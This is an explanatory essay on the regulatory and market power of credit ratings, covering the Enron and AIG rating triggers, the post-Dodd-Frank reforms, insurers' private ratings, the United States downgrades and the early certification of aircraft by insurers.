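S&P had made $690 million payable without realising it. The rating agencies learned about the trigger from a filing that Enron made on 19 November, and Enron's managers told S&P that they hadn't known about it either. If Enron didn't pay by 26 November, the partnership could sell its assets. These included a Brazilian gas company that Enron hoped to sell for $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron May Be Forced to Settle $690-Million Debt*. CSFB reported that the lenders agreed to wait until mid-December, so even this trigger left some room for negotiation.

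Enron was using up cash much faster than the note alone would explain. On 21 November CSFB estimated that Enron had spent about $3 billion in a month on collateral, margin payments, debt service and overheads, and had about $1.5 billion left. The estimate doesn't separate collateral required by downgrades from collateral required by price movements. Enron had also warned in its filing that it might not survive if another downgrade forced it to repay $3.9 billion of partnership debts, according to Fox News' *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning*.

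That downgrade came on 28 November, as a rescue merger with Dynegy, a rival energy company, was collapsing. Enron went from investment grade to bankruptcy in four days. The triggers probably hastened the bankruptcy, but they do little to explain why Enron failed. It had already admitted overstating more than four years of earnings, its shares were trading at just over $1, and the agencies downgraded it because they no longer expected the merger to happen.

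### The downgrade Moody's held back

The efforts to protect Enron's rating are a better measure of its force. On the evening of 7 November, a Moody's committee voted to cut Enron to Ba2, two notches below investment grade. At about eight the next morning, an analyst called Enron to say that Moody's would announce the downgrade that day. Enron replied that it might soon receive up to $1 billion of new equity, and Moody's agreed to wait for the details.

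Within an hour the chief executive of J.P. Morgan Chase telephoned Debra Perry, a senior managing director at Moody's. Perry told Senate staff that no bankers that senior had ever contacted her about another company's rating. A Citigroup executive reached the head of Moody's in a taxi. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who had joined Citigroup, asked the Treasury official Peter Fisher what he thought of calling the agencies. Fisher refused to call them.

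Moody's had objected that Dynegy could withdraw from the merger too easily. Dynegy could do so if Enron's rating fell, among other reasons, so the rating and the merger depended on each other. During a three-hour meeting that afternoon, J.P. Morgan Chase offered another $250 million of capital. Dynegy then agreed to remove the clauses that worried Moody's. The committee met again that evening and settled on Baa3, the lowest investment grade.

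The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs concluded that new information, not improper pressure, had changed the decision. The evidence supports this conclusion, since the terms of the merger did change. But the episode shows how much power the triggers had given Moody's. In one day, and without any legal authority, it got a buyer and two of the country's largest banks to renegotiate a merger worth billions of dollars.

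### AIG in September 2008

AIG was an insurance and financial company with $1 trillion in assets. One of its units, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a particular debt defaults. HousingWire reported that by September 2008 it had sold this protection on $441 billion of assets, including $57.8 billion of securities tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers.

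Many buyers could demand collateral long before a default. As in Northfield's contract, the amount could rise when the insured securities lost value or when AIG's rating fell. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion because the swaps' market value had fallen, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), which summarises the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. The request did not depend on a downgrade. By August 2008 AIG had posted $16.5 billion of collateral in all, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*.

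AIG had already publicly estimated what a downgrade could cost. In a quarterly filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008), it said that a cut to A1 by Moody's and A+ by S&P would let its partners demand up to $13.3 billion more. Those grades are five notches above the bottom of investment grade. AIG and its partners had chosen this threshold themselves, and none of the capital rules described in the previous section used it.

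Some partners could also end their contracts. In a memo dated 2 September, *Liquidity and Access to the Primary Dealer Credit Facility*, Vincente (2008) put these terminations at $5.4 billion if both Moody's and S&P downgraded AIG. Ending a swap could require far more cash than AIG had lost on it. If a security with a face value of $1,000 had fallen to $900, AIG would have lost $100 but might have to pay the full $1,000 and take the security in return.

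S&P and Moody's warned publicly that they might downgrade AIG. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) notes that AIG was already likely to need billions more for its swap partners, even without a downgrade. On 15 September, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all cut AIG's rating. One of S&P's reasons was AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs", and the downgrade immediately increased those needs.

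ProPublica puts the extra collateral at $14.5 billion. Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put it at $20 billion, according to Life Insurance International's *Countering criticism of the Federal*. The larger figure may include payments to end contracts, since ProPublica's figure plus Vincente's $5.4 billion is $19.9 billion.

On 16 September the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in AIG. Federal aid authorised for the company eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Enron had received no such help. Fisher had concluded in 2001 that Enron's collapse would not spread through the financial markets.

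By ProPublica's figures, AIG had posted more collateral before the September downgrades than the downgrades themselves required. The earlier demands built up over more than a year, and in that time AIG raised $20 billion from private investors. The downgrades left it no time to raise more. AIG had also put money from its securities-lending business into mortgage investments, and it lost $99.3 billion in 2008, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (2015). Without the triggers it might have lasted longer, but it would still have had those losses.

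### Why a fatal verdict is hard to issue

When a rating trigger is large enough, the rating changes the risk it is supposed to measure. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of default over the next year if it stays at BBB-, but an 80% chance if an agency cuts it to BB+ and its partners demand collateral. If the agency waits, the firm will probably survive, and if it downgrades, the firm will probably fail. Either rating will probably look right afterwards, so the outcome can't show which decision was better.

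The agency also has reason to demand stronger evidence before it acts. Let p be the chance that the firm is unsound and will fail whatever the agency does. Let F be the cost of downgrading a sound firm, and L the cost of leaving an unsound one at investment grade. Downgrading is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + L)

If a mistaken downgrade only raises the firm's interest bill, F might be 1 and L might be 4, so the agency should downgrade once p passes 20%. If a trigger would turn the same mistake into a bankruptcy, F might be 16 with L still at 4, and the agency should wait until p passes 80%. Its analysts may be just as honest and well informed in both cases. The problem arises no matter who pays for the rating, although an agency paid by the issuer has a further reason to wait.

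L may grow too, because while the agency waits, investors go on lending to an unsound firm and more contracts come to depend on its grade. If L also rose to 16, the threshold would fall to 50%. But the investors who might lose money later are scattered and often unaware that a decision is pending, while the firm and its bankers know about it. In November 2001, they were on the phone within the hour.

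An agency can partly avoid the dilemma by downgrading a weakening firm early. Northfield could probably survive the $50 million demand triggered by a cut from A- to BBB+. The danger comes at lower ratings, where the demands rise steeply, so an agency that knows the schedule has good reason to act well before the firm reaches them. Agencies could hardly do this with Enron's $690 million note, because nobody had told them about it.

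### Whether the agencies delayed

The agencies testified under oath in March 2002, at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing published as *Rating the Raters* (2002). John Diaz of Moody's said its rating committee knew what a downgrade would do to Enron when it voted for one, and that this knowledge would not have stopped it from downgrading. The vote on 7 November is good evidence for his claim. Perry and the head of Moody's had also told the bankers that any damage to the wider markets was a matter for the government.

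Ronald Barone of S&P said the agency knew about the Osprey and Marlin triggers and had counted $2 billion to $4 billion of Enron's outside obligations as debt when rating it. He agreed that S&P itself could have set off the rating half of the trigger, but blamed Enron's deception: "this was not a ratings problem. This was a fraud problem."

All three agencies told Senate staff that the proposed merger was the only reason they kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November. Senator Robert Bennett pointed out that this assumed the merger would go through, bring in enough money and produce a company that deserved investment grade. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Barone thought the merger's chances were much better than even. That may have been his honest estimate, but it also let S&P avoid a downgrade that would have been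 fatal to Enron, and his testimony doesn't show whether this influenced him.

Fear of the triggers explains at most the three weeks between Moody's first vote and the final downgrades, not why S&P had kept Enron at BBB+ since December 1995. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs blamed that on a lack of diligence. S&P's analysts had not read the shareholder document that named Fastow as head of one of the partnerships. When Enron refused to give separate figures for its trading business, no agency threatened to withdraw its rating. When the $690 million note became known, no agency asked whether there were other triggers, and S&P reaffirmed Enron's investment-grade rating the next day.

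Bond investors also give agencies a more ordinary reason to move slowly. After Enron's collapse, agencies began asking other companies about triggers and tried to speed up their reviews, but bond investors complained that faster rating changes would make prices more volatile, CNN (2002) reported. CNN added that agencies were not generally afraid to give large companies bad news, citing the retailer Kmart, which S&P had rated below investment grade for six years. Kmart is a weak comparison, though, because it no longer had an investment-grade rating to lose.

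The agencies' long-run record doesn't show whether they hesitate to downgrade borrowers whose contracts make a downgrade dangerous. *Regulating the Rating Agencies* (Hill, 2005) reports that about 0.5% of debts rated AAA by S&P defaulted over 15 years, compared with 54% of those rated CCC, and concludes that the agencies usually do a good job. But these rates are averages across thousands of borrowers, so they would look much the same if the agencies hesitated over only the few with such contracts.

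AIG is the best evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that an agency will never issue a rating that could destroy a firm. All three agencies downgraded AIG on the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, even though AIG had published an estimate weeks earlier of the collateral calls a downgrade would trigger. The triggers may still have delayed the downgrades. AIG had already reported $26.2 billion of unrealised losses on its swaps by early August.

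## Ratings after Dodd-Frank: deleted from rules, still used, sometimes ignored

After the 2008 crisis, Congress decided that investors and regulators had relied too much on ratings. In July 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, which required every federal regulator to remove ratings from its rules (section 939A). If ratings had force only because rules cited them, deleting the citations should have ended their force.

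### Identify, remove, replace

Dodd-Frank gave regulators a year to find every rule that mentioned ratings or called for an assessment of creditworthiness. They then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard they thought appropriate. Section 939 also struck ratings out of a list of statutes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the large economies coordinate financial rules, was more cautious, asking governments in October 2010 to remove such references "wherever possible".

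In *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, Mollengarden objects that the remedy didn't fit the complaint. Legislators complained of overreliance on ratings, which implies that some reliance is healthy, but then ordered regulators to remove every reference to them. Mollengarden compares this to fighting obesity by making everyone stop eating. The comparison goes a little too far, because banks could still read ratings even though regulators could no longer tell them to.

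The new wording varied a good deal, as these examples from Mollengarden's study show:

| Regulator | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | A foreign bank holding customers' money needs $1 billion of capital or a rating in the top two categories | It needs $1 billion of capital |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Certain deposits must be rated investment grade | The issuer must have "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
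| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions should consider NRSRO reports on brokers | They should consider "external assessments of creditworthiness" |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | No debt below investment grade | No debt below "investment quality" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Foreign banks may pledge commercial paper rated P-1 or P-2 | Still the same in 2017 |

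The first change made the rule stricter, since a small bank could no longer qualify through a good rating. The other changes left bankers more room to keep relying on ratings. Under the Comptroller's definition, an issuer has adequate capacity if its risk of default is low and it will probably repay in full and on time. Investment grade means nearly the same thing, so a banker can cite an investment-grade rating to show that an issuer meets the definition.

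Regulators most often wrote a definition of this kind, according to a 2016 brief from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research that Mollengarden cites. Some instead told banks to use a particular financial model, and others cited a different outside reviewer. Bank regulators replaced the agencies' ratings of governments with country risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD warns that its classifications don't measure the risk of a government's debt and advises against comparing them with agency ratings.

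### Five years on one rule

The SEC did not rewrite its rule for money market funds until September 2015. By then the old rule required a fund to keep 97% of its assets in securities with the top short-term grade. The SEC had considered dropping ratings from the rule in 2008 but decided against it. Most commenters were opposed, and the SEC's inspectors couldn't see what would stop funds from buying weaker debt.

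In 2011 the SEC proposed that a fund's board should decide whether an issuer had the "highest capacity" to pay its short-term debts. Commenters doubted that they or the SEC could tell such issuers from the next group down. In 2014 the SEC tried "exceptionally strong capacity" and illustrated the phrase with definitions from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Commenters found this no clearer. Under the final rule, the test is only whether a security "presents minimal credit risks". The rule doesn't define that phrase but lists factors to consider, such as the issuer's finances and sources of cash.

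A downgrade from the top grade used to move a security automatically into the group that could make up only 3% of a fund. Now the fund's board weighs the downgrade as one piece of evidence. Funds' behaviour probably changed less than the law did, because the SEC wanted them to take about as much risk as before and expected their advisers to keep watching for downgrades. When a regulator rewords an old threshold, a rating is still the easiest way to show that a bond meets it.

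### Where ratings survived

Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, concluded that the reforms had little or no impact. The paper is most favorable to bank regulators. The FDIC told banks that they could consult ratings but must also document other evidence and make the final decision themselves. Partnoy found ratings still in use in almost every other area.

The law still required ratings in some cases. Congress had missed references to ratings in several federal statutes, including one that lets a highway project draw on a federal line of credit only if two agencies rate its senior debt investment grade. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a BBB- cutoff into new rules on letters of credit. Section 939A didn't apply to state or foreign law either, so California still required the top short-term rating for some of the debt its treasurer sold, and international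 bank capital standards still used ratings.

Investors also kept ratings in documents that no federal rule governed. In late 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, limited the agencies it recognised to Moody's, S&P and Fitch and required its bond programme to average a single-A rating. Capital Advisors Group, which advises companies on investing spare cash, reported in 2012 that slightly more investment policies required AA or AAA ratings than in 2009. A 2014 FSB review found that private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements still relied on ratings. Terms of this kind had drained cash from Enron and AIG.

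Rules that still cited ratings also gave the agencies leverage. Dodd-Frank had ended an exemption that protected NRSROs from liability as experts when a bond prospectus included their ratings. The agencies avoided this liability by refusing to let issuers include the ratings. SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which pass on the payments from pools of loans, to disclose ratings in the prospectus, so the refusal threatened to block new sales. In November 2010 the SEC said it would not act against sellers that left the ratings out.

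Partnoy also points to the agencies' profits. Moody's had a 42% operating margin in 2015, and its shares rose 355% between the signing of Dodd-Frank in July 2010 and January 2017, against 112% for the S&P 500. That starting date exaggerates Moody's lead, because its shares were unusually cheap at the time. Measured from the day Lehman Brothers failed, Moody's gained about 180% and the S&P 500 about 81%. The reform plainly didn't ruin Moody's, but profits can't show whether customers were paying for a licence or for something else.

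Research that Partnoy cites found that after Dodd-Frank, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades carried less information. Ratings should have become more informative if weaker legal backing had made agencies depend more on their reputations. But the same law also increased agencies' risk of penalties and lawsuits, which may have made analysts defensive, so the finding is weak evidence of what removing citations does by itself.

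### Licence, habit or convenience

Partnoy says ratings have survived because they are sticky. Decades of rules taught institutions to rely on them, and stopping is difficult and costly. In *A hard nut to crack*, Mennillo and Sinclair instead attribute the agencies' authority to market participants' shared habit of treating ratings as the measure of credit. A rating is a judgment, but a letter grade looks like a measurement, and it gives people facing an uncertain future something definite to act on. It is useful partly because everyone else knows it too. Only a few agencies can fill this role, because investors would have no common reference point if there were many competing judgments.

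There is some historical evidence for this account. Investors bought rating manuals before any rule mentioned ratings, and the international supervisors who wrote ratings into bank capital standards in 2004 cited existing market practice as their justification. The SEC increased the number of NRSROs from three to ten, yet Moody's, S&P and Fitch kept more than 90% of the market. If customers wanted only the licence, the new holders should have taken more business. A licence doesn't give a small agency the standing of a large one, though it clearly has some value, since companies with a good DBRS rating borrowed more cheaply once that rating counted under the rules.

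Mennillo and Sinclair write that the licence theory would fail, at least in principle, if the market kept using ratings after they were completely removed from regulation. Removal was never complete, so section 939A can't settle whether the theory holds. Companies investing their spare cash provide the closest thing to a clean test, because NRSRO rules didn't govern what they bought. Their reliance on minimum ratings is good evidence against the view that ratings have force only because the law cites them, though some may have copied their limits from regulated funds.

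If reliance on ratings is left over from old rules, it should fade as people replace old documents. If it is a habit, people should also put ratings into new documents. CalPERS and the communications commission did so, which supports the habit explanation. That explanation fits less well with the bond yields described earlier, which responded to Fitch's ratings only at the investment-grade line. Rules and mandates that use that line would produce this pattern, but a general respect for ratings wouldn't.

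Another explanation for the continued use of ratings is that they are easy to check. A pension fund that hires a bond manager needs an investment limit that both sides can verify in a minute. They can do that with "nothing below BBB-", but they could argue, and perhaps go to court, over whether a borrower has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". Neither side has to believe that the rating is accurate, because they only need a test that neither of them controls. They would still need one if regulators removed every reference to ratings from their rules.

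### Mortgage securities after 2008

State insurance regulators replaced ratings for one kind of asset, mortgage securities, before Dodd-Frank passed. Downgrades had sharply raised the capital insurers needed to hold against these securities. In 2009 the regulators' association, the NAIC, hired the bond manager PIMCO to estimate losses on home-loan securities that had no government backing. A year later it hired another investment firm, BlackRock, to do the same for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

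The new method compared a security's expected repayment with its value on the insurer's books. Suppose PIMCO expects a security with a face value of $100 million to repay $80 million. An insurer that has already written it down to $78 million faces no further expected loss, so its holding goes into the safest class. An insurer that still carries it at $95 million faces a further expected loss of $15 million, so its holding goes into one of the riskiest classes. Under the old system, a CCC rating would have put both holdings in class 5. Using the percentages given earlier, the first insurer's capital requirement falls from $7.8 million (10% of $78 million) to about $0.2 million (0.3%).

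Part of that reduction is reasonable, because the insurer has already taken the loss that the CCC rating signaled. But capital is also supposed to cover unexpected losses, and the new method left little for those. In *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013), the economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that by 2012 insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities, compared with about $19.4 billion under the old system.

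The episode shows that a regulator can stop using ratings if it is willing to pay for a substitute. The regulators had hired PIMCO and BlackRock, so the firms had no issuer to please. But they were still private firms without legal power, and their estimates counted because a rule required their use. The regulators had moved the citation from the rating agencies to new reviewers. The change also suited the insurers, which probably helps explain why it happened so quickly.

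### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

For most other bonds, state insurance rules still turn ratings into capital requirements. If an approved agency has rated a bond, the NAIC converts that rating into one of its own designations, and the insurer doesn't have to submit the bond to the NAIC's analysts, the Securities Valuation Office. The same applies to private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the issuer and selected investors without publishing them.

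Private ratings have spread because insurers now lend more outside the public bond market. Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are privately placed, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* cites research finding that private ratings cover 12% of life insurance groups' portfolios, and up to 36% at some firms, after a tenfold increase since 2018.

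Private ratings remove one of the usual checks on a generous agency. Rival agencies, journalists and other investors can attack a published rating. Far fewer people see a private one, and an insurer among them gains from a high grade, much as Thomas McGuire of Moody's described in 1995.

The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research concluding that private-credit ratings systematically understate risk. The agencies say they apply the same methods to public and private debt. A private rating that looks generous might reflect information that only the agency and the lender have. A high yield doesn't prove that a rating is inflated either, because investors also demand extra yield on loans they can't easily sell. Default records would help settle the question, but many of these loans are too new to have them.

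The NAIC is in a poor position to judge agency ratings. It concedes in a policy brief that an agency needs only NRSRO status for its ratings to count, and that regulators therefore rely on agencies "with no oversight". NRSRO status offers little assurance of a rating's quality, because the SEC can't regulate rating methods. Each agency also supplies the table that translates its grades into NAIC designations. In a May 2026 proposal, the NAIC (2026) called this "blind reliance" and counted more than 152,000 securities whose designations had depended on agency ratings in 2024. State regulators had no process for checking whether one approved agency's BBB meant the same as another's.

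In August 2024 the NAIC gave its Securities Valuation Office the power to challenge a rating that it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. The system was due to start in January 2026 but was delayed, according to *Private Credit* by KBRA, a rating agency that is itself an NRSRO. It was operational by 13 August 2026, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). On the older percentages, an insurer holding $1 billion of bonds with private ratings of BBB- needs $10 million of capital, or $45 million if the office decides that the bonds deserve B+.

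*Private Credit Fund Investments*, a law firm commentary on JD Supra, warns that such challenges will make capital requirements less predictable and that insurers may pass the cost of defending their ratings on to customers. The objection has some weight, since ratings are convenient largely because they make capital requirements predictable. But that also lets an insurer know in advance how much capital a generous rating will save.

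The May proposal would go further and examine the agencies themselves. NAIC staff would look for fast-growing agencies and asset classes, and for bonds whose yields were unusual for their grade. An agency with less than two years of data would go straight to detailed testing. The staff would not decide whether any single rating was correct. Agencies that the NAIC already accepts would normally keep that status provisionally for three years during the reviews. In August 2026 the working group in charge sent the plan back for revision.

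At the end of 2026, private ratings still set insurers' capital requirements by default, but a regulator can now overrule them. In September the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). It was also preparing new checks on the ratings and valuation of $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026). In October life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

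### Three downgrades of the United States

While private ratings that few people could see were saving insurers capital, the agencies' most public verdicts had little visible effect. S&P cut the United States from AAA to AA+ on Friday 5 August 2011, after a fight in Congress over the government's borrowing limit. Fitch made the same cut on 1 August 2023, and Moody's lowered its rating from Aaa to Aa1 on Friday 16 May 2025, which left the country without a top grade from any of the three. A downgrade normally makes borrowing more expensive. The Treasury's daily figures for the yield on its ten-year debt show how little of that happened:

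| Downgrade | Yield that day | Next trading day | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, 5 August 2011 | 2.58% | 2.40% | 2.24% |
| Fitch, 1 August 2023 | 4.05% | 4.08% | 4.02% |
| Moody's, 16 May 2025 | 4.43% | 4.46% | 4.51% |

In 2011 the yield fell because frightened investors bought Treasuries, the debt that S&P had just downgraded. American shares lost more than 6% on the Monday. Europe's debt crisis was also worsening that week, so the yield might have fallen further without the downgrade. The small rises in 2023 and 2025 are just as hard to attribute. The Treasury announced larger debt sales in the same week as Fitch's downgrade. In the week after Moody's downgrade, investors were also reacting to a weak Treasury auction and a costly tax bill in Congress. Any effect of the ratings was too small to separate from the effect of other news.

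One reason is that holders had no good alternative to Treasuries. Investors held about $9 trillion of tradable Treasury debt in 2011 and roughly three times as much by 2025. In August 2011 only four American industrial and service companies still had AAA ratings from S&P, and their bonds could have absorbed only a tiny fraction of that money. Germany's government bonds were safe, but they were in euros and had a much smaller market. A bank that needs dollar assets it can sell within minutes will hold Treasuries rated AA+ if nothing better exists.

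The rules didn't push holders to sell either. On the evening of S&P's downgrade, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators announced that banks still needed no capital against the credit risk of Treasuries. According to Mollengarden, the money market fund rule then in force treated government securities as top-tier whatever their rating. A bond cut one notch from AAA is still far above the investment-grade line, and an ordinary bond would even stay in the same NAIC class. A mandate that required AAA from every issuer could have forced a sale, but whoever wrote it could change it more easily than replace the Treasuries.

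The agencies also had little to tell investors that they didn't already know. The federal government publishes its budget, investors had watched the quarrels in Congress on television, and each agency had warned months earlier that it might downgrade. Enron, by contrast, had hidden its debts, so an agency that discovered them would have known something the market didn't. S&P also made a $2 trillion error in its projections of the federal debt, which the Treasury pointed out before the announcement. S&P corrected the figure, changed the emphasis of its reasoning and published the downgrade anyway.

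Similar downgrades could do much more damage in Europe. Mennillo and Sinclair cite research suggesting that downgrades during the euro debt crisis could be self-fulfilling, because they could raise a government's interest costs and make default more likely. Investors could swap Greek bonds for German ones without leaving the euro, and Greece could not create the currency it owed. Because of this danger, European legislators limited how often agencies may rate a member state without being asked, and required them to publish these ratings when markets are closed.

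## Aircraft insurers as inspectors, 1920 to 1972

An insurer that misjudges an aircraft has to help pay for the crash, whereas a rating agency whose grade proves wrong may lose some of its reputation but doesn't repay the investors. In the early decades of civil flying, insurers in the United States and Britain based their claim to judge whether aircraft were fit to fly on this financial stake. The American insurers acted on their own, refusing to cover aircraft that their chosen laboratory had not registered. The British insurers took seats on a private board that took over part of the government's work of certifying aircraft.

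### An American register of pilots and aircraft

Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) grew out of fire insurance. In the 1890s American cities were wiring their buildings for electricity, and fire insurers couldn't tell which wires, switches and lamps were likely to start a fire. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had come to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair, persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory. It opened in 1894 and became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Insurers could consult its lists of approved products instead of testing each one themselves.

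By 1921 the United States had about 1,200 civilian pilots, according to *Safety Takes Flight* by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and no federal agency regulated them. Insurers asked pilots for a written statement of their experience, but many inflated their flying hours or left out accidents, and insurers had no way to check. In July 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association resolved to use UL to inspect aircraft and set manufacturing standards. From July 1921 its members would insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision, stranding and sinking only if UL had registered it.

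UL decided to register pilots too. Applicants had to list their flying hours, training, stunt flying and accidents, pass a medical examination, and name two referees in the aviation industry. Rudolph "Shorty" Schroeder, a well-known test pilot who joined UL in September 1921, wrote to every referee. Registration lasted 12 months, and UL suspended it immediately after an accident.

Registering an aircraft took much less effort. The applicant paid $5, named the aircraft's owner, pilot and manufacturer, and gave details such as its weight and fuel capacity. In return, UL issued a certificate valid for the aircraft's life and a five-letter mark to paint on it. Registration identified the aircraft but didn't show that it was safe.

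Underwriters Laboratories devised a separate airworthiness certificate, valid for a year. One of its engineers inspected the aircraft and filled in a 17-page report. A pilot then flew it and noted the speed, oil pressure and water temperature, while the engineer stayed on the ground for safety.

Between 1921 and 1925 UL registered 44 aircraft and 47 pilots, about 4% of those flying in 1921. Schroeder had recruited 33 inspectors across the country, but UL certified only 11 aircraft as airworthy in that period.

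### Why so few took part

UL could offer pilots and owners little except access to insurance, and few of them could get much coverage in the early 1920s. According to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, the insurance periodical *Eastern Underwriter* noted in 1925 that a lack of insurance was holding back commercial flying. So many pilots had died in crashes that underwriters thought any pilot who flew long enough would die in one.

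Comstock's *Aviation Casualty Insurance*, an article from about 1933, cites actuaries who found that about 25 of every 1,000 regular pilots died each year. At that rate, a pilot had about a 40% chance of dying during a 20-year career (1 − 0.975²⁰). Insurance against such risks was bound to be expensive.

High insurance prices weakened UL's influence over owners. If an owner would pay at most $500 a year to insure an aircraft and the cheapest policy cost $600, the owner would not buy insurance anyway, and so would lose nothing by being denied it for ignoring UL. No federal law stopped owners from flying uninsured.

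The insurers' rule also had a gap. As UL describes it, the rule required owners to register their aircraft, which took a form and $5, but not to get an airworthiness certificate, so UL's judgment of whether an aircraft was sound had almost no practical force. One of the 11 certificates went to an air yacht owned by the millionaire Vincent Astor, who could presumably have flown it without one.

UL says the scheme ended because, by 1923, the industry clearly needed the government to build airports and enforce the same traffic rules everywhere. The industry did need the government, but that doesn't explain why so few owners wanted a certificate in the meantime. Schroeder left in April 1925 to work for an aircraft manufacturer, and the aviation department closed that year.

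UL gave up its aviation work before there was a federal agency to take it over, and for more than a year insurers had neither private nor federal certificates to rely on. Congress first regulated civil flying in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and the government approved its first aircraft design on 29 March 1927, according to *Photo Album*, a history from the Federal Aviation Administration. *Celebrating National Aviation Day*, from UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation that now writes UL's standards, gives a different account, in which UL certified pilots for two years until the government set up the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1923, but that board dates from 1940.

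### What the Air Commerce Act changed

The Act put the Department of Commerce in charge of civil aviation, and the department set up an Aeronautics Branch to do the work. People who flew commercially between states now needed a federal licence and a registered aircraft, whether or not they wanted insurance.

The branch also approved designs, which was much more efficient than approving aircraft one by one. *First Type Certificate*, a government history, describes the procedure. Engineers examined the manufacturer's blueprints, and an inspector visited the factory to check whether it was following them. A company pilot tested one aircraft of the type, and then a federal inspector flew it. If it passed, the manufacturer received a type certificate for the design. The certificate was optional, but without it every aircraft built had to go through the same analysis and tests.

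The branch issued 21 type certificates in 1927, while UL had certified 11 individual aircraft in about four years. Legal compulsion accounts for only part of the difference, because the industry was also growing quickly. From 1926 many new companies competed for mail contracts, and aviation insurance grew with them.

By the early 1930s three groups of insurers wrote most American aviation insurance. Comstock wanted them to use their combined influence to get parachutes for airline passengers, and to set their own safety standards where necessary. Airlines objected to the cost and weight, and thought parachutes would frighten passengers, who wouldn't know how to use them. If the insurers did nothing, Comstock hoped legislation would require parachutes. Passenger parachutes never became standard, so the insurers either didn't press for them or pressed without success.

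### From Lloyd's Register to the Gorell Committee

In Britain, by contrast, the Air Ministry already certified aircraft as airworthy, and the law required owners to have the certificate. The question there was whether a private body should take over certification.

The obvious model was Lloyd's Register, which inspects and grades ships and is separate from the Lloyd's insurance market. In 1936 the Solicitor-General told the House of Commons that a shipowner could not get insurance without a certificate from the Register (Hansard, the official record, *Clause 2 Delegation of Certain Functions*).

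In January 1930 the Hawera Star's *Advice on Aviation* (1930) reported that Lloyd's Register had named the members of a new aviation advisory committee. That April *Insurance of Aircraft* (1930), an article in the Christchurch newspaper the Press, reported the predictions of Edward Lumley, a Lloyd's underwriter visiting New Zealand. Lumley expected a register of aircraft as authoritative as the one for ships, and said "A1 at Lloyd's" would become the standard for aeroplanes too. The Air Ministry was meanwhile giving up some of its control by letting owners of private aircraft go to a joint committee of Lloyd's Register and the British Corporation Register, another ship-grading society.

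In 1933 the government appointed a committee under Lord Gorell, a former junior air minister, to consider how much further it could relax its control. The committee's 1934 report proposed turning the joint committee into an independent statutory authority, the Air Registration Board, which would control the airworthiness of all civil aircraft. It also proposed that fully insured private aircraft should not need a certificate, which would have left the insurer as the main outside check on those aircraft.

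The government agreed to most of this but kept control of larger passenger aircraft on regular services. In August 1934 it invited the main aviation interests to draft a detailed scheme. They formed a committee chaired by the aircraft manufacturer Frederick Handley Page, which submitted its plan in June 1935.

Lloyd's Register chose not to take part. A government spokesman told the Commons in April 1936 that it preferred to leave the new body to "purely aviation and allied interests" (Hansard, 1936). He gave no further reason, but thanked both ship registers for lending their secretaries to help with the drafting. Gorell's committee had wanted to build the board around these two established inspection bodies, whose main business was ships. After both registers withdrew, aircraft manufacturers, operators and insurers were designing a board for themselves.

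### Who sat on the board

The Air Navigation Bill of 1936 let the air minister delegate functions to a body "substantially representative" of operators, constructors (the manufacturers) and insurers. The minister would not choose the members. On 25 May the Labour opposition tried to change that and lost by 234 votes to 122. But the government conceded two seats to people whom the minister would appoint, an independent member and a professional pilot. The National Archives' *Records of the Air Registration Board* gives the final membership:

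| Members | Seats | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 4 | Their trade |
| Constructors | 4 | Their trade |
| Insurers | 4 | Their trade |
| Independent members | 4 | The board |
| Representative of the public | 1 | The minister |
| Professional pilot | 1 | The minister |

The insurers had four of the 18 votes. Constructors and operators together had eight, two short of a majority. But according to an exchange in Hansard (1936), the twelve trade members were to choose the four independents. Constructors and operators held eight of those twelve votes, so by voting together they could have chosen all four independents and had up to twelve votes on their side.

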